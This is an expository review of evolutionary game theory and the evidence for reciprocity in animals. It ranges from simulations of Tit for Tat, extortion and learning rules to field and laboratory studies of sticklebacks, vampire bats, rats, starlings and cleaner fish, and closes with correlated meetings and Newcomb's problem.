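Every equilibrium can break down, so how often a population cooperates depends on how long it stays in each one. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) examined a population of 100 with three strategies: always defecting, always cooperating, and a generous Tit for Tat that forgives one defection in ten. The cost of helping was 70 per cent of the benefit. When fewer than 0.4 per cent of updates were mutations, almost everyone defected almost all the time. When mutations made up about 2.5 to 6 per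 cent of updates, roughly 90 per cent of moves were cooperative.

Frequent mutation keeps introducing generous Tit for Tat players among defectors, so they are more likely to become numerous enough to spread. It also keeps a few defectors in a cooperative population. Generous Tit for Tat then does better than unconditional cooperation because it helps defectors less often, so unconditional cooperators cannot drift in.

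*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) extended this to populations of up to 100,000 and to strategies that can respond in any way to the last one or two rounds. When cooperation broke down, it was usually because reciprocators had drifted towards leniency. In a population of 1,000, mutation rates between 0.5 and 5 per cent produced a variety of cooperative strategies that slowed this drift, and the population cooperated nearly all the time. In populations of 1,000 or 10,000, cooperation remained common even when the cost of cooperating was 99.7 per cent of the benefit. But in a population of 100, more frequent mutation shortened the cooperative periods.

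The outcome also depended on which mutants appeared. Nowak's mutation process favoured strategies that almost always or almost never cooperate in a given situation, and cooperation was much less common when mutants were spread evenly over all possible strategies. García and van Veelen had also argued that how new strategies arise matters more than the players' sophistication. Their simulated populations had a mutation rate of only 0.01 per cent, which may explain why defection returned so often.

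In some snowdrift games, two players do best by taking turns cooperating, and remembering more than one round helps them do this. In Nowak's simulations, populations whose players remembered only one round often settled on patterns in which the same player kept the advantage for a long time, and earned less than they could have. Populations whose players remembered two rounds reached the highest possible payoff.

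Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, found a similar benefit of memory among players who meet only their neighbours on a network. They assumed weak selection and asked what ratio of help's benefit to its cost is needed for players to cooperate more than half the time. If a network requires a ratio of 8 in a single meeting, endless repetition lowers the requirement to about 3.2 when players respond to their partner's last move, and to 1.8 when they also respond to their own. Remembering more rounds lowers it further. But if players respond with certainty to their partner's last move alone, as in Tit for Tat, any rate of error removes the whole benefit of repetition.

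### Starting again with a new partner

Retaliation such as Tit for Tat's cannot deter an animal that leaves after each defection and finds a partner that knows nothing about it. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies cooperation when partners can start again. In its model, each player follows a fixed sequence of moves and repeats the last one forever, but whenever two partners' moves differ, both return to the start of their sequences.

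If everyone always cooperates, a mutant that defects at once earns 5, then starts again with a new partner and earns 5 again. A stable cooperative sequence therefore has to begin with a period of mutual defection, which economists call hazing. Suppose the residents defect once and then cooperate. A mutant that also defects in the second round earns 1 and then 5, an average of 3, which is as much as the residents earn by cooperating. If the residents defect twice first, a mutant that defects again in the third round earns 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.33, which is less than it would earn by cooperating. Nobody has to know a new partner's history, because everyone goes through the same hazing when they start again.

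Universal defection remains stable in this model, but fewer starting populations lead to it as the sequences get longer. If the sequences have seven moves and future rounds count almost as much as the present one, at most one starting population in eleven ends in universal defection. Russell and colleagues proved that this share approaches zero as the sequences get longer. But the populations in their simulations usually settled on more hazing than stability required, which wasted some of the gains from cooperation. If partners sometimes start again by accident, the share of starting populations that end in universal defection no longer approaches zero. With these payoffs, cooperation is impossible when this happens in half the rounds or more.

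### Extortion

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player who remembers only the last round can sometimes fix the relation between its own average payoff and its partner's, whatever the partner does. They called such strategies zero-determinant. Some are extortionate, including one that cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating with a defector, 7/26 after defecting against a cooperator, and 0 after mutual defection. In an endless game with the usual payoffs, its average payoff exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as its partner's does.

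The partner does best by cooperating every time, which earns it about 1.9 a round and the extortioner about 3.7. The partner could punish the extortioner by defecting, but both would then earn 1, so a partner that only tries to increase its own payoff keeps cooperating.

Extortion is not stable in a population, however, because two extortioners eventually stop cooperating and earn 1 each. An unconditional cooperator earns 1.9 against an extortioner, so it can invade. Extortioners also earn 1 against defectors, so they can drift into a population that always defects. Cooperators can then spread once extortioners make up slightly more than half the population. García and van Veelen describe extortion as a possible catalyst of cooperation but never a stable outcome of evolution.

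Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, notes that opponents cooperate with a player who uses a zero-determinant strategy because they learn, not because they are rational. An opponent that did not adjust its behaviour would have no reason to start cooperating. Ueda also examines an assumption in the theory of endlessly repeated games, that the players' average behaviour settles down in the long run, and uses an inequality to describe what the strategies achieve.

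### Learning within a lifetime

Learning can replace selection in these models, but it doesn't always lead to cooperation. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues simulated pairs of players who began with random strategies and repeatedly tried small changes. Each player kept a change only if it raised their own payoff. In a donation game whose benefit was twice its cost, only about 6 per cent of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority in mutual defection.

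McAvoy and colleagues then gave one player a different rule. When the two players' payoffs were similar, it usually kept changes that raised their combined payoff, and when the payoffs were far apart, it usually kept changes that made them more equal. Most pairs then learned to cooperate, even though the other player still cared only about its own payoff. When both players start by defecting, the player with the new rule begins to cooperate occasionally, at a loss. It can then make its cooperation depend on what its partner does, until the selfish partner also gains by cooperating.

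Learning rules can also evolve. When players changed their learning rules much more slowly than their strategies, the rule based on both players' payoffs could invade a population of selfish learners. When they changed both at similar speeds, selection favoured selfish learning, because a learner that accepts an early loss needs time to recover it.

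## What holds cooperation together among unrelated animals

In theory, selection can preserve a strategy of returning help if partners meet often enough. Finding two animals that help each other is not enough to show that they use such a strategy. Under Leimar and McNamara's strict definition, reciprocity requires that two individuals exchange help, that each could gain immediately by cheating, and that each withholds help from a partner that cheats, much as Tit for Tat does.

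They also point out that the founding papers offered little evidence. In 1971 Trivers discussed two examples from other species, cleaner fish and the alarm calls of birds, and neither fits this definition. A grouper has reason to spare the small fish that cleans it because it will need cleaning again, and a bird that spoils a predator's hunt by calling may discourage the predator from coming back. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested many possible cases in 1981 but proposed no decisive test for any of them.

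### Sticklebacks that inspect a predator

When small fish notice a predator, one or two often leave the shoal, swim towards it, wait a few seconds and return. They find out what kind of predator it is and whether it is likely to attack. A fish that approaches with a companion runs less risk, but it would be safer still if the companion went slightly ahead. In 1987 Manfred Milinski put single sticklebacks in a tank with a live predator at one end and a mirror at the side. In some trials the fish's reflection kept level with it, like a companion sharing the risk. In others the mirror was angled so that the reflection seemed to fall behind. The sticklebacks went closer to the predator when the reflection kept up, and Milinski concluded that they were playing Tit for Tat. Lee Dugatkin got almost the same results with guppies.

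In *Tit for Tat*, Milinski, Külling and Kettler (1990) tested sticklebacks with live companions instead of reflections, which move only when the fish does. They trained two sticklebacks to swim towards a light, one on each side of the test fish, behind one-way mirrors so that the companions could not see it. One companion swam right up to a trout. The other seemed to stop halfway because a screen hid the rest of its route. The 48 test fish came closer to the trout beside the first companion. The experimenters then added a second screen so that both companions seemed to stop halfway. For two or three runs, the test fish still tended to go further beside the companion that had cooperated before. The experimenters compared this to Tit for Two Tats, but they could not rule out that each fish had learned on which side to expect company.

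Tit for Tat is a strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the argument also depends on whether the animals' payoffs match that game. In *Cooperation under predation risk*, Milinski, Lüthi and colleagues (1997) measured the danger of approaching a predator by moving dead sticklebacks on wires towards six hungry pike. At the closest distances, a lone fish had a nearly 0.9 risk of being caught, while two fish side by side had a risk of about 0.5 each, because the pike never caught both. When one fish lagged by a body length and a half, the leader faced almost 90 per cent of the pair's risk.

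Suppose a fish gains *v* from inspecting the predator, on a scale where death is a loss of 1, and learns as much from slightly behind its partner. Two fish that advance together then get *v* − 0.5 each. If one lags, it gets about *v* − 0.1 and its leader gets about *v* − 0.9. If neither approaches, both get 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if *v* lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Nobody has measured *v*, and live fish may face lower risks because they can flee.

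Other researchers doubted that the fish were responding to each other's cooperation. *On the Spurious Occurrence of Tit-for-Tat in Pairs of Predator-Approaching Fish* (1997) describes experiments with *Gambusia*, another small shoaling fish. The experimenters measured how closely two fish kept together with no predator in view, and how a lone fish moved with a predator in view. Adding the two effects accounted for all the movements that had looked like Tit for Tat. A fish that stays near company and also approaches predators will advance when its companion advances and stop when it stops. This explanation fits the mirror experiment well. It fits the last runs of the 1990 experiment less well, because the test fish still responded differently to two companions that were by then behaving identically, though the difference was short-lived.

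### Blood sharing in vampire bats

Common vampire bats live entirely on blood and die within two to three days without it. A bat that has fed often regurgitates blood for a roostmate that has not. Wilkinson (1984), in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, recorded 110 donations in Costa Rica, 70 per cent of them from mothers to their pups. For 21 of the others, he knew how closely the bats were related and how often they roosted together. Sixteen were between close relatives and only one between unrelated bats, but all 21 pairs had roosted together more than 60 per cent of the time. He concluded that relatedness and the opportunity to reciprocate mattered equally.

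Wilkinson also kept nine bats from two distant populations in captivity and deprived one of food each night. Twelve of the 13 donations he saw were between bats from the same population, nearly all of them unrelated. On six occasions an unrelated bat had the chance to feed a hungry bat that had fed it before, and it did so four times. This was more often than chance would predict, but the sample was small.

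Other biologists suggested that bats feed non-relatives by mistake, or to stop them begging. Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, tested these explanations on 20 bats that had lived together for years. Over two years they deprived one bat of food on each of 48 days. Donors started the sharing more often than hungry bats did, so harassment was an unlikely cause. How much one bat gave another depended mainly on how much it had received from that bat, a factor 8.5 times as important as relatedness. About 64 per cent of the pairs that shared were unrelated, close to the 67 per cent expected if relatedness made no difference.

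These results do not show that a bat gives because it has received. In *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (2013), Carter and Wilkinson report that the size of a donation was only weakly correlated with the partner's last donation (*r* = 0.28). A hungry bat had four donors on average, and giving and receiving balanced only over long periods. Two bats that fed each other because they often roosted together would show the same balance. Carter and Wilkinson therefore proposed preventing a bat from repaying its partner and seeing whether the partner then gave less.

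In *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats*, Carter (2015) temporarily prevented the females in seven pairs, including four mothers and their adult daughters, from feeding each other, though other bats could still feed them. When the pairs could share again, their bonds seemed unaffected, so the bats were not playing a strict Tit for Tat. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (2015) studied 14 females and 28 possible donors. The researchers kept a female's past donors from feeding her by removing them or by depriving them of food at the same time as her. Afterwards, some of these donors gave her much more than before and others much less. Females that had fed more unrelated bats had more donors, which may explain why a bat with relatives in the roost also feeds unrelated bats.

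A bond that has lasted for years may survive a few missed meals even if it depends on repayment in the long run, so Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, watched new bonds form among female bats from two distant sites in Panama. Over 15 months, grooming developed in 78 per cent of the possible pairs of adult strangers, but food sharing in only 16 per cent. A bat that a stranger eventually fed groomed that stranger more and more until the first donation, after which the rate levelled off. Thirteen pairs of strangers came to feed each other, compared with about five expected by chance. The first donations came after 18 days on average when strangers were housed in pairs or fours, compared with 232 days in a large group where familiar partners were available.

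Carter and colleagues interpret this as raising the stakes, in which an animal tests a partner with minor help before giving help that requires a greater sacrifice. *Long‐term cooperative relationships among vampire bats* analysed the first six hours that 35 of these pairs spent together and found that early behaviour did not strongly predict later cooperation, so the testing must take longer than a first meeting. Observers estimate how much blood a bat receives by timing how long it licks the donor's mouth. In the 2013 experiments this time closely matched the weight gained, but Sopka, George and Carter (2025), in *Does Mouth-Licking In Vampire Bats Serve Other Functions Besides Food Sharing?*, asked whether licking might also have other uses, as mouth-to-mouth exchanges do in social insects.

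### Rats and blue jays in the laboratory

Norway rats provide the clearest evidence that an animal adjusts its help to what a partner has done. *Reciprocity* (Schweinfurth and Call, 2019) describes the standard experiment, in which one rat can pull a platform that brings food to another rat but not to itself. Each test rat meets one partner that pulls for it and one that does not. Up to six days later the roles are reversed, and the test rat pulls more for the partner that helped it. Rats also repay food with grooming and grooming with food. They do not repay food that arrives while another rat is merely present, so a good mood after eating cannot explain the result.

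Female rats, but not males, also help strangers more after receiving help from any rat, which biologists call generalised reciprocity. They give over 20 per cent more to a rat that has helped them personally. The help rats return does not match the amount they received, so Schweinfurth and Call think rats remember only an attitude to a partner, based on their last encounter. *Assessment of help value affects reciprocation in Norway rats* reports a later experiment that suggests a longer memory. Rats pulled less for partners that had been unhelpful in a previous study than for unfamiliar partners, even though both had now helped them.

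The rats' behaviour meets the strict definition's requirement that help depend on past help. It is less clear that they face a real temptation to cheat. Pulling a platform takes little effort, and rats have to learn the task. In other experiments, with rewards that matched a Prisoner's Dilemma, rats mostly stopped cooperating. In one, they cooperated with each other in almost half the trials, but the sequence of their moves matched neither Tit for Tat nor Win–Stay Lose–Shift. Leimar and McNamara add that nobody knows how much such exchanges matter to rats in the wild.

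David Stephens and his colleagues ran similar tests with pairs of captive blue jays. The birds did not learn to cooperate when the food rewards matched a Prisoner's Dilemma. They were able to learn the task, because they did cooperate when it earned them more food whatever the partner did. In 2002 Stephens's team tested whether the jays defected because animals strongly prefer immediate food. In some treatments, food accumulated in a clear box before the bird could eat it, which reduced the appeal of a quick gain. Cooperation stayed high only when food accumulated this way and the partner reciprocated. Jays can therefore sustain reciprocity under some experimental conditions, but their preference for quick rewards may prevent it in the wild.

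### Neighbours and nest helpers

Pied flycatchers, small woodland birds, mob owls and other predators near their nests, and neighbours often join in. Indrikis Krams and colleagues placed a stuffed owl at one pair's nest and prevented one neighbouring pair from helping while another joined in. They then put owls at both neighbours' nests at the same time. The first pair usually helped the neighbours that had helped them.

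Leimar and McNamara think flycatchers may have other reasons to join mobs. Parents nesting near the predator usually start a mob, and birds that arrive later run less risk and benefit if a larger mob drives the predator away. Birds of other species often join too, and keeping track of who owes help to whom across species would take surprising mental ability. These arguments explain why flycatchers join mobs in general, but not why a pair would choose the neighbour that had helped it over the one that had not.

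The longest field study, *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025), covers 410 nests of superb starlings in Kenya over 20 years. Up to seven pairs in a group breed at once, and on average about five other birds help each pair feed its young and guard the nest. Helpers favoured relatives, but more than half the help from birds that had stayed in their birth group went to non-relatives. Most birds switched between breeding and helping during their lives, so a breeder could later help a bird that had helped it.

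Earl and colleagues found that the two birds had helped each other in 142 of the 528 pairs where they could have seen it, an average of 272 days apart. After accounting for kinship, birds in these pairs helped each other at 2.7 times the rate of other pairs. The pattern was clear among birds that had joined from other groups but absent among females born in the group, which never bred there. The total help a bird received from the whole group did not explain the pattern. Three breeding seasons of data were enough to detect the preference for relatives, but detecting returned help took at least 27.

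Earl and colleagues found that certain birds help each other over many years, but their study does not show that one bird helps because the other did. They counted a pair as reciprocal if each bird helped the other at any time. Two birds might also favour each other for another reason, such as a shared interest in keeping the group large.

### Selfish acts that benefit others

Cooperation can last without reciprocation if helping already benefits the helper. Suppose a hawk attacks a flock and catches one bird at random. A lone bird that joins a flock of nine cuts its risk of death from 100 to 10 per cent, and the risk to each of the others falls from 11 to 10 per cent. Biologists call this by-product mutualism, because each bird helps the others as a by-product of protecting itself. A bird cannot cheat by taking protection without providing it, because its presence protects the others. The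 blue jays that cooperated when doing so brought a larger reward whatever the partner did were in a similar position.

Animals can also invest in producing such a benefit. In 1986 Richard Connor coined the term pseudo-reciprocity for cases in which one individual helps another because the other's selfish behaviour then benefits the helper. Some Central American acacias provide ants with hollow thorns to live in, nectar and protein-rich food. The ants attack insects that feed on the leaves and bite back vines that touch the tree. If making the food reduces the tree's growth by 1 unit and the ants prevent 5 units of damage, the tree gains 4 units overall. An ant colony that left the tree undefended would save some effort but lose its home and food as the tree declined. The ants therefore have little temptation to cheat, so this cooperation does not need the threat of retaliation that Tit for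 Tat relies on.

Outsiders can still exploit such arrangements. The ecologist Daniel Janzen described an ant that lives in acacias and eats the food they produce without defending them. It can abandon a dying tree because its colonies mature quickly. The pseudo-reciprocity explanation therefore applies only to partners whose success depends on the helper's.

It may also apply to the starlings. Adults in larger groups survive better, so a bird that helps raise an unrelated chick may benefit later from the larger group. But Earl and colleagues found that helpers preferred particular unrelated breeders, even though any surviving chick would have enlarged the group.

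### Choosing among partners

An animal that can leave a bad partner does not need to punish it. Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein used the term biological markets for exchanges in which individuals choose among partners that offer something they need. *Half a century of evolutionary games* (Li Richter and Lehtonen, 2023) includes plants and their pollinators among the examples. The best-studied market is on coral reefs, where the cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites from the skin of larger fish, known as its clients. The wrasse prefers to eat the mucus that protects the client's skin, but doing so harms the client.

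Suppose a client fish carries ten parasites worth 1 each to the cleaner, and a bite of mucus is worth 3. A cleaner that bites immediately gets 3 and the client leaves, while one that removes all the parasites gets 10. It could do better still by eating nine parasites and then biting, for a total of 12. But if the client then goes elsewhere for its next visit, the cleaner loses the 10 it could have earned from that visit. Clients that range widely can switch to another cleaner, but those with only one cleaning station in their territory often chase a cleaner that bites.

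Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested both responses in an aquarium, using plastic plates as clients. The cleaners preferred prawn to fish flakes, but as soon as a cleaner ate prawn, the experimenters took the plate away or chased the cleaner with it. In both cases the cleaners learned to eat more flakes before taking prawn. On the reef, cleaners also tend to serve clients that can go elsewhere before those that cannot.

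Markets among animals do not always work like human ones. A field experiment did not confirm what economic reasoning suggests, that a cleaner can provide worse service when there are more clients per cleaner. In a model by Leimar and McNamara, service could improve or worsen with more clients, depending on how the cleaner searches for food on them.

The freedom to leave can also help cheats, unless switching partners carries a penalty, such as a period of hazing, or animals can detect cheats. Choosing partners can also produce what looks like reciprocity. *Reciprocity in group-living animals* (2017) distinguishes partner control, in which an animal changes how it treats the same partner, from partner choice, in which it moves its help to a better one. Both lead animals to help those that help them most, and the review found that partner choice is more important in primates.

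### Punishment and sanctions

Punishment that leaves the punisher worse off and benefits others is itself a form of cooperation, so using it to explain cooperation requires explaining why animals punish. Plants that host bacteria have a simple reason to punish. Soybeans and other legumes grow nodules on their roots, where bacteria called rhizobia turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, in return for sugars. Many strains can live on the same plant, so a strain that stopped supplying nitrogen would save energy and still live off a plant that the others kept healthy.

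In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues prevented rhizobia from supplying nitrogen by replacing the air around the nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen. The bacteria then produced about half as many offspring, apparently because the plant reduced the oxygen reaching the nodules. If a cheating strain would otherwise leave 120 descendants for every 100 left by a cooperating one, this sanction would cut its total to 60. The plant benefits because it stops feeding nodules that give it nothing. It only has to respond to how much nitrogen each nodule supplies, without remembering individual bacteria.

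Honeybee workers punish cheating among relatives. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that other workers eat most of these eggs within a day but leave many of the queen's. If the queen has mated with ten males, a worker is related by only 0.15 on average to another worker's son, compared with 0.25 to the queen's son. A gene for eating workers' eggs can therefore spread, even though each worker would be more closely related to her own son. Because few of their eggs survive, workers gain little by laying them. In 2006 Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten species of bees and wasps and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where nestmates destroyed more of them. Workers' restraint therefore depends partly on coercion, as well as on kinship.

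Some bacteria retaliate for individual attacks. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can stab a neighbouring cell with a tube loaded with toxins, and often fires at the spot where another bacterium has just stabbed it. William Smith and colleagues modelled this response in 2020 and found that a cell that fires once for each attack does poorly, because the attacker has already struck. Retaliation succeeds if the cell fires back several times. *P. aeruginosa* did fire more than once for each attack when they set it against the cholera bacterium, which fires at random. This is Tit for Tat with harm instead of help. It shows that a cell can respond to what its neighbour does, but not that bacteria exchange favours.

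### How common is reciprocity?

Leimar and McNamara conclude that biologists increasingly favour explanations other than reciprocity, and cite a review that found firm evidence of reciprocity to be rare. Schweinfurth and Call think it may be widespread. They count any exchange as reciprocity if each partner's help depends on the other's, whether the cause is an automatic response, a recent good experience, an emotional bond or a calculation. This definition includes even plants and the fungi on their roots, because each gives more to partners that provide more. Both sides exclude pseudo-reciprocity, so they mostly disagree about how closely an exchange must resemble a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

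Schweinfurth and Call argue partly against researchers who require animals to calculate losses and gains, a test that most human favours would fail. Leimar and McNamara's strict definition does not require calculation, but it does require an immediate gain from cheating, which is hard to measure. According to Carter and Wilkinson's review, nobody has shown a temporary loss of fitness from helping in any proposed case. They doubt that anyone could, because an act that benefits an animal in the long run already raises its expected lifetime fitness. Firm cases are therefore rare partly because of the standard. For vampire bats and starlings, though, the evidence also doesn't show that a partner gives less because it has received less, which is easier to test.

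The alternatives predict different responses if an experimenter prevents one animal from helping another but leaves it present and healthy.

| What sustains the help | If the helper has no other partner | If it has other partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Retaliation** | It gives less to this partner | It gives less to this partner |
| **Partner choice** | It continues to help | It moves its help to others |
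| **Pseudo-reciprocity** | It continues while the partner's selfish acts still benefit it | The same |
| **Kinship** | It continues to help | It continues to help |

The bat experiments did not meet these conditions, because researchers stopped donors from giving by removing them or depriving them of food, which also made them absent or hungry. Playing recorded calls can separate the effect of an animal's help from the effect of its presence. Dwarf mongooses take turns watching for predators, and when researchers played recordings that made particular animals seem to be on guard more often, groupmates groomed those animals more later that day. Earl and colleagues suggest similar experiments with starlings, in which recordings could simulate a bird that is present but cannot help.

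The mongoose result shows that animals can reward help, but a test of retaliation would have to make a reliable partner seem to stop helping. *Reciprocity versus pseudo-reciprocity* argues that the two mechanisms in its title can operate together. A starling might benefit from a partner's survival and still give more to partners that help in return, so an experiment may find that it reduces its help without stopping entirely. Carter and colleagues recommend studying newly formed relationships, because one failure to help may have little effect on an established one.

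## When selection and rational choice favour different acts

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who reasons will defect, because defecting earns more whatever the partner does. Yet selection can preserve cooperators that play such a game and cannot reason at all. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. A strategy spreads when the individuals that use it leave more offspring than the average member of the population.
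2. The number of offspring they leave depends on the encounters they actually have, and so on which strategies they meet.
3. Users of different strategies may meet different partners. Altruists may live near other altruists, for example, and animals may avoid a known cheat.
4. A reasoner who chooses an act for a single encounter treats the partner's behaviour as fixed and picks the act that earns more against it.
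5. An act can therefore earn less against every possible partner and still earn more on average, because those who perform it meet better partners.
6. Selection then preserves the act, although each individual that performs it would gain by switching if its partners stayed the same.

If all strategies meet the same mixture of partners, the third step fails, and selection and reasoning mostly agree.

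### Where selection and reasoning agree

In *Game Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2007) argues that spiders and fish behave as if they were rational because rivals whose genes made them behave otherwise have died out. The definition of an ESS supports this, since every ESS is a Nash equilibrium with itself. A perfect reasoner who joined a population at an ESS, knew how the others behaved and met them at random could do no better than to behave as they do.

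Selection also works against strictly dominated strategies. Viossat (2011) describes avoiding them as perhaps the most basic principle of rational play, and Akin (1980) showed in *Domination or Equilibrium* that replicator dynamics remove them if every strategy is present at the start. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between two strategies' shares changes at a proportional rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperators earn 1 + *p* less than defectors when a share *p* of the population cooperates. The ratio of cooperators to defectors therefore always falls at a proportional rate between 1 and 2. If each unit of payoff adds 1 per cent to an animal's growth rate per generation, a population goes from 99 per cent cooperators to 99 per cent defectors in 460 to 920 generations.

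### Dominated strategies that survive

Akin's result depends on how strategies spread. Under the replicator equation, a strategy gains new users only through its existing users, as when offspring copy their parents. People who revise their behaviour may instead consider every available option, including those that hardly anyone uses.

*Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2011) proves that selection can keep a strictly dominated strategy in use. The proof covers any dynamic that meets four mild conditions: behaviour changes smoothly as payoffs change, it tends towards better-paying strategies, it comes to rest only at Nash equilibria, and an unused strategy gains users when it is the best reply. The main example adds a "feeble twin" to Rock–Paper–Scissors, a fourth strategy that does the same as Scissors but always earns slightly less.

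Suppose that a win earns 1, a loss costs 2 and a draw earns nothing, and that the twin always earns 0.1 less than Scissors. Now and then each player picks one of the four strategies at random and, if it pays better than the current one, switches with a probability proportional to the gain. When nearly everyone plays Paper, Scissors earns 1 and the twin 0.9, so for every ten players who switch to Scissors, nine switch to the twin. Players who use the twin move to Scissors only slowly, because they gain just 0.1. Before many have switched, Rock becomes the best reply and the population moves towards it. Because losses outweigh wins, the population never settles, and the twin gains new users each time Paper becomes common. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, the ratio of twins to Scissors players would shrink at a constant percentage rate and the twins would die out.

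Hofbauer and Sandholm's calculations show that a dominated strategy can stay fairly common even when it is much worse than the strategy that dominates it. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) traces the effect to rules for switching strategies that favour rare ones. Standard imitation doesn't favour rare strategies, because a player who copies a random neighbour seldom meets one. But some plausible kinds of imitation do, and these can also preserve dominated strategies. The result therefore casts doubt on claims about learning more than on claims about genes.

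Inheritance can preserve a different kind of inferior strategy. Suppose a win at Rock–Paper–Scissors earns 4, a draw 1 and a loss nothing. Someone who plays all three equally often earns about 1.67 against any of them. A fourth strategy earns 1.6 against each of the three and nothing against itself, while the three earn 1 against it. A rational player would never use the fourth strategy, because the even mixture is better against every opponent. But if animals inherit only the four pure strategies, none of them plays the mixture. When one generation replaces another all at once, the shares of the three original types can swing more and more widely, until at most two of them are common at any time. The average payoff is then at most 1.5, which is less than the fourth strategy earns while it is rare, so the fourth strategy spreads.

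*On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) showed that a strategy which is never a best reply can survive in this way. If animals can also inherit mixed strategies, the only strategies that survive are those a rational player could defend, given some belief about equally rational opponents. Players who inherit the rule "choose the best reply to the last generation" may fail to displace players who inherit a dominated strategy. When the mix of strategies in the population keeps fluctuating, the best reply to the last generation may do badly in this one.

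Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, found a condition that rules out all these cases. The condition is that whenever a mixture earns more than a pure strategy, the strategies in the mixture must grow faster on average than the pure strategy. The continuous-time replicator equation satisfies this condition.

### Correlated meetings and two theories of decision

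In all these cases the players meet at random. If they don't, a strictly dominated strategy can take over the whole population, even under the replicator equation. In his 1994 paper *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms connected this possibility with a dispute about how a rational person should choose.

When animals meet at random, the expected fitness of a strategy is the sum of its payoffs against each possible opponent, weighted by how common that opponent is in the population. When meetings are correlated, each payoff must instead be weighted by the probability that an animal with this strategy meets that opponent. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”*, points out that both sums also appear in decision theory. To calculate the expected value of an act, the statistician Leonard Savage used probabilities that are the same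 for every act, while the philosopher Richard Jeffrey used probabilities conditional on the act.

In evidential decision theory, which grew out of Jeffrey's work, the rational choice is the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. In causal decision theory, it is the act with the best expected effects, regardless of what the act merely indicates. The two theories lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous. In Binmore's version, one box contains a dollar and a second contains two dollars or nothing. Alice may take the second box or both. Bob, who always predicts her choice correctly, has put two dollars in the second box only if he predicted that she would leave the first. An evidential reasoner takes only the second box, because people who do so get two dollars and people who take both get one. A causal reasoner takes both, because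 Bob has already filled the boxes and the first adds a dollar either way.

Cooperation with a similar partner has the same structure. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, half of the population cooperates, and animals meet their own type 80 per cent of the time. The table shows what each act would earn on average with each type's usual partners.

| | With a cooperator's partners (80% cooperate) | With a defector's partners (20% cooperate) |
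|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| **Defect** | 4.2 | 1.8 |

A causal reasoner compares the two acts while holding the partner's act fixed, and defecting earns more whichever act the partner chooses. But cooperators in this population earn 2.4 and defectors 1.8, so cooperation spreads. A cooperator that switched to defection and kept its partners would earn 4.2, but animals that inherit defection don't have those partners. An evidential reasoner who used the conditional probabilities would also compare 2.4 with 1.8, and would cooperate.

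The same assortment can preserve cooperation once it is common. In the last table *r*, the measure of assortment in Hamilton's rule, is 0.6. When nearly everyone cooperates, a cooperator earns 3, while a rare defector meets a cooperator only 40 per cent of the time and earns 2.6. With these payoffs, cooperators can invade a population of defectors if *r* exceeds 1/3, and once common they resist invasion by defectors if *r* exceeds 1/2. Between these values the two types coexist. For example, a third of the population cooperates if *r* is 0.4.

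Correlation can favour harmful acts in the same way. *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms 2007) describes a game called Prisoner's Delight. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn nothing, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 1 and the defector 2. Defecting is strictly dominated. It is also spiteful against a cooperator, because the defector loses 1 and deprives its partner of 2. If animals met the opposite type as often as their numbers allowed, defectors in an evenly split population would earn 2 and cooperators 1. Defectors would then spread until they made up two thirds of the population, at which point they would meet one another often enough to lose their advantage. If they started below one third of the population, they would die out.

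Skyrms maintains that every explanation of cooperation in a real Prisoner's Dilemma depends on some mechanism that correlates acts. This is compatible with the observation by Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, that Tit for Tat can evolve among animals that pair at random, although the two claims seem to conflict. Even with random pairing, Tit for Tat correlates acts, because after the first round it cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors.

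None of this settles which decision theory is right. The 80 per cent in the example applies to animals whose acts follow from an inherited type. A person who deliberates and then defects does not change what the partner does by defecting, and may not be typical of either group. Barrett and colleagues report the usual view that people who make evidential choices in Newcomb's problem confuse cause with correlation. Selection can't involve that mistake because it involves no prediction. It depends on how many offspring each type has actually produced, and a correlation affects that number whatever its cause.

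### Has correlation changed the game?

Binmore denies that any of this shows a dominated strategy doing well. He calls it the fallacy of the twins to argue that two rational people who face the same problem will make the same choice, so each should cooperate, because both cooperating is better than both defecting. He accepts the conclusion for identical twins whose genes determine their behaviour, but says that there is then really only one player, and the argument is "a correct analysis of the wrong game". In a Prisoner's Dilemma the players choose independently, so if their choices are correlated at all, they are playing a different game. He applies the same reasoning to voting, where thousands of people may think as you do but won't stay at home because you do.

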